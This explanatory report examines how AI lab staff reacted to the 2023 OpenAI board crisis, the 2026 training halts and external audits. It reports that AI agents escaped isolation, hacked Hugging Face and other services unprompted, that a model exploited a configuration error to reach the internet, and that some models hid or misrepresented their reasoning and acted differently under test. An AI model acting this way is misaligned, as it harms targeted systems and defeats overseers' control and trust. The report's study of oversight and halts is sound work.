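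On Sunday Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, but the board refused to reinstate him. Murati had told a director that she planned to bring him and Brockman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Within hours Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft. Microsoft also committed to hiring any OpenAI employee who wanted to join them, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. On Monday, however, Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that Microsoft had not yet commented on hiring the whole staff, and that the assurance came from the employees' letter.

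That letter reached the board on Monday 20 November. Its signatories wrote that they might resign and join the Microsoft group, and that they would do so "imminently" unless the board met these demands, which Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprints:

- all current board members resign;
- the board appoints two new lead independent directors, "such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd";
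- the board reinstates Sam Altman and Greg Brockman.

Nearly 500 people had signed when Neowin published the letter. Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* reported more than 500 signatures from roughly 770 employees, and by the end of the day 747 had signed, or 97% of the staff. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, one of the directors the letter asked to resign, also signed, having apologised publicly for his part in the dismissal.

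The remaining directors did not agree to the staff's demands that day. Late on Monday Anna Makanju, a vice president, told staff in a memo that talks would continue in the morning. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, and Brockman came back too. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. Fortune (2023) reported that D'Angelo stayed and that Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and the economist Larry Summers joined him. The staff had won the reinstatements and one of the two directors they had suggested, but not the departure of the whole board. They accepted the compromise, so it is not known how many would have left.

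### Whether the board acted for safety

The board said it dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with it. In a second statement on Sunday, the directors wrote that his lack of transparency had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They called the dismissal the only way to defend OpenAI's mission of ensuring that advanced AI benefits humanity. They did not announce a halt or name a dangerous model.

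Fuller accounts came out in a lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI brought by Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and now owns a rival. In video testimony, Toner described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to Fortune (2026). The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified the directors had "real doubts" about whether they could trust what Altman told them, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

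One of McCauley's examples directly concerned safety. *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider report, summarises her testimony that Altman had wrongly claimed legal clearance to launch GPT-4 Turbo in India without a review by OpenAI's internal safety board. Sutskever had included the episode in a 52-page memo to the outside directors, but he conceded in his deposition that he knew of it only through Murati. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review.

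The other parts of the memo he described were mostly about management. He accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining executives and of setting them against one another. He had thought about Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was no longer clearly friendly to Altman. Murati, who supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, testified that her own concerns were "completely management related".

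OpenAI later hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. According to OpenAI, the firm examined more than 30,000 documents and conducted dozens of interviews. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Altman Returns to Board After Probe Clears Him* (2024) reports that the firm attributed the decision to a loss of trust between Altman and the board, not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm also concluded that the directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen the turmoil, according to OODA Loop (2024).

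OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so the finding is hard to check. Taylor and Summers, who oversaw it, had both joined the board through the settlement that brought Altman back. GeekWire reported that Altman and Microsoft executives had discussed candidates for the new board in a text thread that became a trial exhibit. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers.

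The witnesses had interests too. Musk's lawyers called several of them to damage Altman. Sutskever's criticism carries some extra weight because he would lose money if OpenAI suffered. CTech's *Ilya Sutskever reveals $7 billion OpenAI fortune during trial* reported his testimony that he owned about $7 billion of the company. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI. The verdict does not settle why the board dismissed Altman, however, because Musk's case was about whether Altman and OpenAI had betrayed a charity.

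WilmerHale's finding and McCauley's testimony can both be true. A board may have no particular fear about a product and still refuse to rely on a chief executive whose account of a safety review it doubts. On that reading, safety was one reason candour mattered so much to the directors, but their stated purpose was to restore their own oversight, so the dismissal was only indirectly motivated by safety. Staff had even less reason to see it as motivated by safety, because they had seen neither the memo nor the GPT-4 Turbo example when they signed.

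### Why the threat worked

Brockman's resignation on Friday did not change the board's mind. A company can usually replace one person, even a founder, while the person who leaves gives up a job and any unvested shares. If almost everyone leaves, the company loses the people who can run and improve its models, and the board is left in charge of very little. The South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were already considering writing their OpenAI holdings down to zero.

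A mass resignation is hard to organise because each person wants to leave only if the others do. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Suppose the board has refused the demands, and Omar, an engineer at OpenAI, must decide whether to carry out his threat to resign. The table shows what each outcome is worth to him in millions of dollars, counting his future pay, his unvested shares and his wish to keep working with the same people. The figures are invented and leave out his vested shares, on the assumption that he keeps them either way and that one engineer's departure would not change their price.

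| Omar's choice | Most colleagues stay | Most colleagues leave |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at OpenAI | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| Leave, with no Microsoft offer | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Leave, with the Microsoft offer | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Without the offer, Omar does better by staying, whatever his colleagues do. If they stay and he leaves, he gives up a good job. If they leave, OpenAI becomes a poor place to work, but by leaving too he would be looking for a job at the same time as hundreds of others, and he might never work with them again. Everyone in his position reasons the same way, so a threat to leave would be empty.

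Microsoft's offer makes leaving more attractive in both columns, especially when most colleagues leave, because Omar can then continue the same work with the same people under the same leaders. If the others stay, he still prefers to stay (2.0 versus 1.2). If they leave, he now prefers to leave too (1.5 versus 0.5). The game has two stable outcomes, in which either everyone stays or everyone leaves, and Omar's choice depends on what he expects the others to do.

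Let p be the chance, in Omar's view, that most of his colleagues will leave. Leaving is the better choice if

1.2(1 − p) + 1.5p > 2.0(1 − p) + 0.5p,

which holds when p is above about 44%. A public list of 747 names could easily raise his estimate beyond that. Signing was also much cheaper than resigning. If the board gave in, nobody had to go anywhere, and if it refused, Omar could still change his mind. Each new name also lowered the risk of punishment.

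The table probably understates what researchers could have earned without Microsoft. Rivals were pursuing them, and Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, offered to match the full pay and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. But researchers who accepted his offer would have joined a different team and done different work, and Microsoft's offer also covered recruiters, lawyers and support staff. Even so, OpenAI's leaders did not assume that people would move together. On Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support to avoid losing researchers "to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

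It is less clear why the directors yielded, since a threat to destroy the company would have little force if they were willing to accept that outcome. Murati had texted Altman that the letter "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. When executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, Toner replied that this could be consistent with the mission, according to Sutskever's deposition.

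Microsoft's offer also changed the board's choices. A mass resignation might otherwise have scattered the staff and slowed their work, but the offer meant that most of them could have resumed the same research under Altman at a company where the nonprofit board had no authority. A director who cared only about safety could reasonably have thought that worse than taking him back. Investors were also exploring legal action, and the directors had lost Sutskever's support.

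### Why staff signed

Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading a tender offer for employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The sale was due to close at the beginning of December, and the buyers had not yet sent the money. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, called the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Private trading in OpenAI's shares, which had valued the company at over $100 billion the week before, stopped on the day he was dismissed. Staff therefore had a strong financial reason to want him back, and the previous section's model of a single employee's choice would predict open opposition from many of them.

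If money was the main motive, the employees with the most equity to sell should have signed first, and new employees with nothing to sell should have signed late or not at all. OpenAI knows how much equity each employee held, and whoever kept the list may know when each person signed, but nobody has published a comparison. The final total would not help much, because all but about 23 people signed. The signers probably included many recent recruits with few vested shares, which suggests that the tender offer was not the only reason. Sutskever testified under oath that he was not worried about losing his equity that weekend, though on his lawyer's instruction he refused to say what it had been worth. He had voted for the dismissal while holding a stake in the company, but he may not have expected to lose money, since he did not foresee that employees would "feel strongly either way".

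Loyalty to Altman would explain the messages of support that staff posted online and their demand for his return. But some signatories plainly had other reasons. Murati had complained in writing about his management since 2022, and Sutskever had recommended his dismissal. Keeping Murati as chief executive would have been the best test of loyalty, since an equally large revolt against a leader the staff knew and trusted would have pointed to attachment to Altman himself. Instead the board replaced her with Shear, an outsider, on the same night Microsoft made its offer. The signatories listed the change among their complaints, so some may have been reacting to Shear's appointment or to the general disorder.

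The staff who signed the letter also complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations, "despite many requests for specific facts". The board did have evidence in Sutskever's memo, and staff would probably have believed Murati as a witness. But Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her own conversations with the directors had contributed to the decision. If the board's silence caused the revolt, an early explanation should have stopped many people from signing, though this can't be tested now. Murati and Sutskever knew the reasons best and signed anyway, which shows that an explanation would not have been enough for everyone. But they may not have been typical, since both were executives who had spent the weekend hearing that the company was about to collapse.

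Pressure from colleagues probably added names to the letter. Many employees posted the same sentence, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and anyone who did not join in was easy to notice. People familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that staff had pressed Sutskever to change sides. Some of the pressure came from above. Altman discussed with Murati when to send the letter, and Shontell understood that a venture capital firm had helped to draft it. McCauley testified that she had heard second-hand reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". There was no secret ballot that Monday to show how much of the 97% was due to pressure. The speed at which the list grew is weak evidence of pressure, because it would also have grown quickly if everyone had agreed from the start.

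The most direct evidence of an ordinary signatory's motive comes from Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI and testified for Musk's side in 2026. She said she had signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She believed Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. She testified more than two years later, after leaving the company, and might have been embarrassed to have supported Altman. Still, she gave a safety reason for signing under oath, and her account matches the signatories' claim that the board had "undermined our mission".

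Campbell's reasoning also helps to explain how the list reached 747 names. Once Altman had a job at Microsoft and hundreds of colleagues had threatened to follow him, OpenAI's collapse became a real possibility. Employees who wanted to sell shares had reason to prevent it, as did those who believed in the company's mission or liked their team. All of them could do so by signing the same letter, even if they thought the board had been right about Altman. The number of signatures is therefore very weak evidence of how many people held each motive. Anonymous interviews could still reveal something, though after several years people may remember their motives in ways that suit them.

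### Whether staff would do the same over a halt

The revolt depended on several conditions that may not be present in a halt. Staff believed that the company might not survive, whereas a halt of a few weeks leaves a developer with its people, its products and most of its value. Employees could not check the directors' reason because it concerned private conversations with the chief executive. A board that orders a halt can usually show staff the test results behind it, unless they are too dangerous to circulate. Many of OpenAI's senior managers also supported the letter, including Murati, who had been interim chief executive until the night before.

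When a chief executive orders a halt, those managers are normally the people carrying it out, and opponents would have to organise without them. A halt that directors impose against the chief executive's wishes would be closer to the events of 2023. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can halt a release in this way. A popular chief executive could then resign, a rival could offer jobs to the whole staff, and employees would face much the same choice as Omar. They might choose differently if they had seen convincing evidence of danger. OpenAI's staff showed in 2023 that they could overturn a board's decision within days, but they had not been asked to accept a halt, and most of them had not heard the board's case.

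## How staff responded to the training halts of 2026

Between July and November 2026, managers at OpenAI and Anthropic halted several kinds of work on their most capable models. The staff who spoke up mostly wanted more caution, and no organised opposition is known. But most of the halts were short and dealt with faults in the companies' own systems. They required much less of staff than a long halt would if it left rivals free to pull ahead.

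### The Hugging Face incident and what stopped

In July OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It weakened their safeguards to see their full abilities and ran them as agents, which act on a computer without a person approving each step. The agents got past the controls meant to isolate them, compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' models. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. METR later investigated the agents' behaviour.

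The halts that followed affected different stages of the work. In pretraining, a model learns general patterns from a very large body of data. In reinforcement learning, it then attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Researchers also run models to test them. Most details in the table come from the companies' own posts: OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra*, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

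| Company | What stopped | For how long | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use internet tools | From July, with work restarting case by case | Limited code execution, restored "fairly quickly" |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Smaller-scale work |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller-scale training and tests |
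| OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 20 September to 1 October | Work on less capable models |
| Anthropic | Outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills | No end date announced by 31 August | In-house tests, after a brief stop |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still stopped on 31 August | Most reinforcement learning, which had resumed by then |
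| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Product releases |

OpenAI halted training in September after a second breach, in which a model in training used a configuration error to reach an outside chatbot over the internet. unwire.hk's *Anthropic、OpenAI 開發中模型 實力太強難以控制 員工憂無法安全推出* (2026) gives the dates of the halt. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that OpenAI kept its models off the internet when training resumed. Anthropic's summer halts also followed breaches. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in July the company had disclosed three incidents in which its agents took unauthorised actions.

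*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's explanation of Anthropic's November delay. He wrote that the company wanted better alignment (models that more reliably behave as people intend) and better protection for its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. No incident led to the delay. Amodei promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied by January.

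Staff had reason to complain about these measures. OpenAI's August post acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many tests and training runs of its coming model, Astra, were still on hold when the post came out. Some of the burden also outlasts the halts. OpenAI now uses automated systems to monitor its models at work, which it estimates takes an extra 20 units of computing for every 100 monitored. A team with a fixed computing budget would therefore have about a sixth less for its own research.

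### Calls for more caution

On 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support "an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, points out that they did not ask anyone to slow down immediately. They wanted the option to be ready if "capability development rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in ABC7, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026).

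The number of signatures grew to 1,224 within a day, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The programmer Simon Willison reported 1,324 in early August, the latest available count.

Signing did not put most of these people at odds with their managers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and their companies endorsed the statement. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to the launch-day list copied in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Some may have feared for their careers, and others may have disliked publicity.

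In September some staff began to press their own executives. The New York Times interviewed a dozen employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google for a report carried by The Irish Times. Six of them said that workers were urging top executives to pause development until it had proper safeguards. The appeals intensified after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and one employee wrote to colleagues that "Jacob took the group chat public."

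Two days later Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which aims to help workers jointly "hold a company to its safety commitments". She encouraged people who kept their jobs to ask "how to use your leverage in staying". In Hirschman's terms, she was trying to make voice more effective for those who had not chosen exit. The Times did not report how many members the coalition has.

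OpenAI's second halt began 12 days after Coxon resigned, but the immediate cause was the new breach. The appeals may have made executives act sooner, or they may have made no difference, since OpenAI had already halted training in August after a similar failure.

By late November the disagreements had shifted to what companies should do with the models they had already built. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates spoke to the news site Axios for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026). They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful unreleased models could be made safe enough for the public. In tests, some of these models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether.

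People debated whether to keep the best models for internal use. Doing so would protect the public from misuse but not from a model that escapes, as the July agents did before any release. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that Anthropic might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could delay releases. Several employees still felt that executives no longer appreciated how serious the risks were. Mills does not say how many people held each view, and the people most willing to talk to a reporter may have been the most worried.

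### Signatures and headcounts

OpenAI had an estimated workforce of fewer than 10,000 in February 2026, and Google's parent, Alphabet, had nearly 200,000 employees the year before, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Anthropic has about 5,300. If OpenAI had 10,000 staff and all 1,324 signatories worked there or at Anthropic, they would make up about 9% of the two workforces. Including Alphabet lowers the share to about 0.6%, but that figure means little because most of Alphabet's employees have nothing to do with training AI models. It would be better to compare the signatories with the number of people who do this work at each company, but that number is not public.

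The February article was about a letter in which Google and OpenAI workers asked for limits on military uses of AI. The letter had just over 200 signatures when Axios counted them. *Pacing the Frontier* attracted far more signatories, but it was open to staff of more companies and two employers had endorsed it.

Employees who did not sign the statement cannot be counted as opponents. Some never saw it, and others avoid petitions or thought their work in accounting or sales gave them no standing to sign. Some may also have refused because they wanted training to stop at once and found the request too weak. OpenAI's staff had feared for their company's survival in November 2023, but employees who ignored the 2026 statement risked nothing comparable.

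The signatures are not evidence that staff supported the halts. OpenAI announced its two-week halt three weeks after the statement came out, and the signatories had asked for a future power that governments would help to create. An engineer could have signed in the hope that an international system would spare her own company from having to stop alone.

### The missing opponents

The New York Times and Axios spoke to dozens of people close to these debates, and neither describes any staff calling the halts needless, complaining about lost computing time or a missed launch, finding ways around the restrictions, or leaving for a company that was moving faster. The people whose departures made news thought development was going too fast.

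This is weak evidence that staff agreed with the halts. Both articles were about alarm inside the companies, so the reporters had most reason to seek out alarmed staff. Opponents had less need to talk to the press, because the executives already wanted to resume training and anyone who objected to a two-week halt could wait for it to end. Objecting would also have been awkward just after the company's own agents had broken into another business.

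Staff can also object in ways that outsiders would not notice. OpenAI reviewed its research jobs one by one to decide which could safely restart. A researcher who thought the halt excessive could tell the reviewers that hers was harmless, and she might be right. If she left for a rival a few months later, her move would look like any other change of employer.

Hiring may also have left Anthropic with fewer opponents of halts than other developers had. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi quotes Amodei as writing that many recruits had chosen the company because of some responsible practice. thezvi suspects that some candidates say this to seem a good fit for the job. Staff who learned to speak this way when they applied might also hesitate to tell colleagues that a halt was a waste of time.

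Employees now have fewer opportunities to keep work running after an order to stop. By November OpenAI had built a system called Control Room, which gives every research job an identifier. Before a model produces output, the software that runs it must get permission from Control Room. After a stop order the software rejects further requests, and all output ends within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, nothing runs. OpenAI also checks constantly for models running outside the system, according to The Insider. These checks guard against disobedience by models as well as people, so they are not evidence that employees had evaded a halt. Anthropic said in August that it was building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

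An employee who wants to resist must therefore try to influence the people who decide when to stop and restart, or the rules they follow. A manager can argue that the evidence required before a restart is unreasonable, or press for exemptions. Outsiders will rarely know whether the manager is resisting the halt or giving an honest opinion.

Meta is the obvious destination for a researcher who thinks other developers are too cautious. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. In effect, he defended halts that companies choose for themselves but rejected a coordinated one.

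Some of Zuckerberg's own staff, including Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and some vice presidents, had asked for something different by signing *Pacing the Frontier*. Meta declined to comment on the statement. Signing was probably riskier there than at a company that had endorsed it, so each signature from Meta is stronger evidence of conviction. Many others at Meta may agree with Zuckerberg but see no reason to say so, because the company already follows the policy they prefer.

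### Halting alone and halting together

*Pacing the Frontier* was about coordination. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who later started another AI company, wrote beside his signature that the statement helps people see that others share their concern. He hoped that companies would begin designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Pachocki later called for companies to agree to slow down "as needed". Some staff who appealed to their own executives in September may have wanted a halt regardless of what rivals did, but the Times report does not separate that request from calls for coordination.

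The earlier model of Lena's choice implied that an employee could favour a coordinated halt and oppose a unilateral one, and an example with two companies shows how. Suppose Lena still holds all of her $4 million of shares. She compares each possible halt with a world in which neither her company nor its only rival stops:

- If one company halts alone, she values the reduction in risk at $100,000, because the other soon builds a similar model. If both halt, she values it at $700,000.
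- Her shares lose 10% of their value if only her company halts, and gain 10% if only the rival does. If both halt, they lose 2.5%.

Adding the two effects gives her total gain or loss.

| | Rival carries on | Rival halts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lena's company carries on** | $0 | +$500,000 |
| **Lena's company halts** | −$300,000 | +$600,000 |

Lena does better if her company keeps training while its rival does, but she prefers that it halt if the rival halts. She can therefore argue against a unilateral halt and then sign a petition for a coordinated one without changing her mind about the danger or about money.

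Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harder version of the problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by breaking an agreement, even though both would be better off if everyone kept it. Lena would be in that position if she valued the lower risk from a joint halt at $500,000, which would make the halt worth $400,000 to her overall. She would prefer that to no halt, but would gain $500,000 if the rival stopped while her company secretly continued. An agreement among people like her would need inspections. Anthropic called for a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to pacing in its assessment of its own security incidents.

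A unilateral halt can also be worthwhile if rivals are likely to copy it. Given the figures in the table, Lena should support one if she thinks the rival has a more than one in three chance of following. Altman had a similar hope when he told staff in September that voluntary slowdowns might become normal. Both companies halted some work that summer, but each was responding to its own incidents, so this is poor evidence that one halt causes another.

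The table also helps explain why the halts of July to October could have been easy to accept. OpenAI's agents had escaped from its network, and repairing that network reduced the chance of another escape whether or not Anthropic or Google stopped anything. If Lena valued the repair at $500,000, a unilateral halt would leave her $100,000 better off even if her shares fell 10%, and a two-week halt should lower their value by much less than 10%. A researcher could approve of fixing the network and still oppose a long halt meant to slow the whole technology.

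Anthropic's November delay was closer to the harder case, because no breach forced it and rivals could keep training. It did not visibly hurt shareholders: the shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei's essay appeared, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But the rise is weak evidence that the delay cost the company little. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its prospectus, and index funds had to buy the shares that day for an unrelated reason, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company had also released two models on 9 November, so it still had new products to sell.

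Tech Trenches also objects that nobody outside Anthropic can confirm when pretraining would have begun or when it does begin. Some employees can, because they know whether the computers are idle. This makes them useful witnesses to a halt as well as possible opponents of it.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training if its models' abilities outran its ability to control them. The company worried that the world could become less safe if one careful developer stopped while others continued. The employee who led the rewriting of that promise had argued for the change for about a year. This shows that people inside a safety-minded company openly opposed a binding promise to halt alone, and did so for safety reasons. Anthropic later delayed pretraining without its rivals, so its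 staff were evidently able to accept a unilateral halt once managers had chosen the time and length.

OpenAI's leaders drew a similar lesson from their company's September halt. On 30 November they cited the competitive disadvantage it had caused as a reason for common standards, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under their proposal, developers would have to show that they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour before building more powerful ones. If rivals accepted that rule, an OpenAI employee could support the next halt without expecting the company to fall behind. The proposal also suits OpenAI's commercial interests, since its competitors would have to take the same precautions.

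### China and competition law

A halt coordinated among American companies would still be unilateral with respect to Chinese developers, who would be free to continue. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of such a lead, and four to nine delays of that length would eliminate it. An engineer who accepts one short halt but objects to a series of them may simply be concerned about losing this lead.

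Whether the American lead is worth protecting depends on what an employee fears most. Someone who mainly fears an authoritarian government having the best AI has a strong reason to oppose long halts, while someone who expects developers to lose control of their models will be less reassured by an American lead. Amodei takes a position between the two, rejecting a stop to development as "both infeasible and undesirable" but wanting to slow it down enough to make it safe.

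Some halts may also protect the lead. Anthropic used its delay partly to guard its model weights, and a rival that stole them would have the finished model without months of catching up. The argument that halts let China catch up is therefore strongest against long halts that leave security unchanged. *Pacing the Frontier* partly answers this argument by calling for an international effort, but it does not explain how to persuade China to take part.

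A shared promise to stop training could also look like a breach of American competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. Good intentions may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down a professional body's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to dangerous engineering. Two people with knowledge of the matter told the Times that AI companies feared an antitrust case if they arranged a slowdown among themselves.

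Antitrust law does not stop a company from halting alone, and employees are free to ask the government for a system that would apply to everyone. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust law or impose the same limits on all developers. Employees therefore have good reason to doubt a private deal between chief executives on antitrust grounds, but little reason to oppose government-authorised coordination on those grounds.

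### How managers introduce a halt

*Overcoming Resistance to Change*, published by Lester Coch and John French in 1948, describes an experiment at a pyjama factory in Virginia. The workers were paid more when they produced more, and they disliked changes to their jobs because they worked more slowly and earned less while learning the new method. The researchers compared ways of introducing small changes, such as stacking or folding the garments differently.

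Managers told one group of 18 workers about the change and the new pay rate, and answered questions. A second group of 13 chose representatives to help plan the new job. All the workers in two smaller groups, of eight and seven, took part in the planning. Managers also showed some of the workers two identical garments, one of which had sold for twice as much as the other, to explain why costs had to fall.

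Output in the first group dropped from about 60 units an hour to around 50 and stayed there. Some workers deliberately held back production, and 17% quit within 40 days. The group with representatives recovered in about two weeks. The groups in which everyone took part recovered within days and went on to produce about 14% more than before. Nobody in the three participating groups quit during those 40 days. When the researchers later moved the remaining members of the first group to another job and let them all help plan it, their output recovered quickly too.

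The numbers were small, since 17% of 18 workers is three people. French, Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås tried a similar experiment with nine groups in a Norwegian footwear factory and reported in 1960 that participation had not raised output. It had improved some attitudes, mainly among workers who regarded taking part as legitimate. The decisions the Norwegian workers could make also had less to do with how fast they worked. In a 1981 critique, Carla Bartlem and Edwin Locke argued that the American groups had differed in other ways, including the training and explanations they received. They suggested that workers may have cooperated because they understood the change and thought the pay rate fair, rather than because they had helped plan the change.

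No comparable experiment exists for AI developers, and little is public about what managers told staff when the halts began. The Business Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that Altman told a company-wide meeting in September that OpenAI could slow down, perhaps together with other developers, but also raised the main objection to a unilateral halt, which is that some developers might refuse to join.

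OpenAI publicly explained its August halt in terms that employees could check against what they knew. It described the breach, listed the new security requirements and said that safety research would be among the first work to restart. Its rules gave research teams a part in later decisions. When its monitoring system flagged a likely serious violation, the safety, security and research teams had 30 minutes to show that the alarm was false, and OpenAI expected them to pause the work if they could not.

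Anthropic's public messages were less consistent. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Just over two weeks later it disclosed that it had already paused some training and testing. The two statements may have concerned different work, but they could have confused employees who relied on them. The company disclosed the pretraining delay in its October prospectus, and Amodei explained the reasons at length five weeks later. Employees may have heard a fuller account internally much earlier.

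Neither company has said that it let staff at large help design a halt, so their experience cannot show whether participation reduces resistance. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors gave staff almost no explanation and faced a revolt. The contrast with 2026 fits Bartlem and Locke's emphasis on understanding. But the 2023 board had removed a popular chief executive, while the chief executives ordered the 2026 halts, so the difference in explanation may have mattered little.

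A developer can consult researchers before a halt about what should trigger one, since it cannot hold a long consultation while an agent is breaking into another company. After the halt, it can consult them about which work restarts first and how much evidence a restart requires. If it consulted some teams and not others, it could compare the two groups' compliance, complaints and departures during the next halt.

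## How staff respond to external auditors and embedded evaluators

An audit requires staff to explain their work to outsiders, including the parts that went wrong. No public report describes an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic refusing to help an auditor, and the few who have spoken about audits want them to go deeper. Most of the limits on what auditors can see appear to come from management. But an employee who dislikes an audit can do nearly as much damage by giving vague answers or replying slowly as by refusing to help, and the auditor may not notice.

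### What an audit asks of staff

| Kind of audit | What assessors can see | What staff must give |
|---|---|---|
| Test of a finished model | The model's answers and actions | A little technical help |
| Inquiry after an incident | Logs, messages and other records from a set period | Interviews about what went wrong, and help in finding and reading records |
| Embedded evaluation | Models in training, monitoring records and safety documents, over weeks or months | Regular conversations, and openness about unfinished work |

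An inquiry can show who set up a faulty system and who ignored a warning, while a test of a finished model reveals almost nothing about the people who built it. An embedded evaluator may find an engineer's mistake before the engineer's manager does.

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models work against their developers, argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that this is too late. A model can do harm inside the company long before release, as OpenAI's agents did in July. It may also recognise a test and behave differently. Much of the danger also depends on things that an auditor has to learn from records and staff because no test of the model can show them, such as whether the company monitors every copy it runs and how people respond to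 an alarm.

### What auditors have seen at OpenAI and Anthropic

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI let three researchers examine its records: Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. They published their findings as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI at first gave them two days in its offices, then invited them back twice, for six days in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

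The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of the investigation and confined it to the week of the attack on Hugging Face, although the agents had been breaking into systems for two months. The investigators still produced a 91-page report. They had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Wijk said the AI analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning. The investigators had only a few days on site, which left little time to check such errors with staff who knew the systems.

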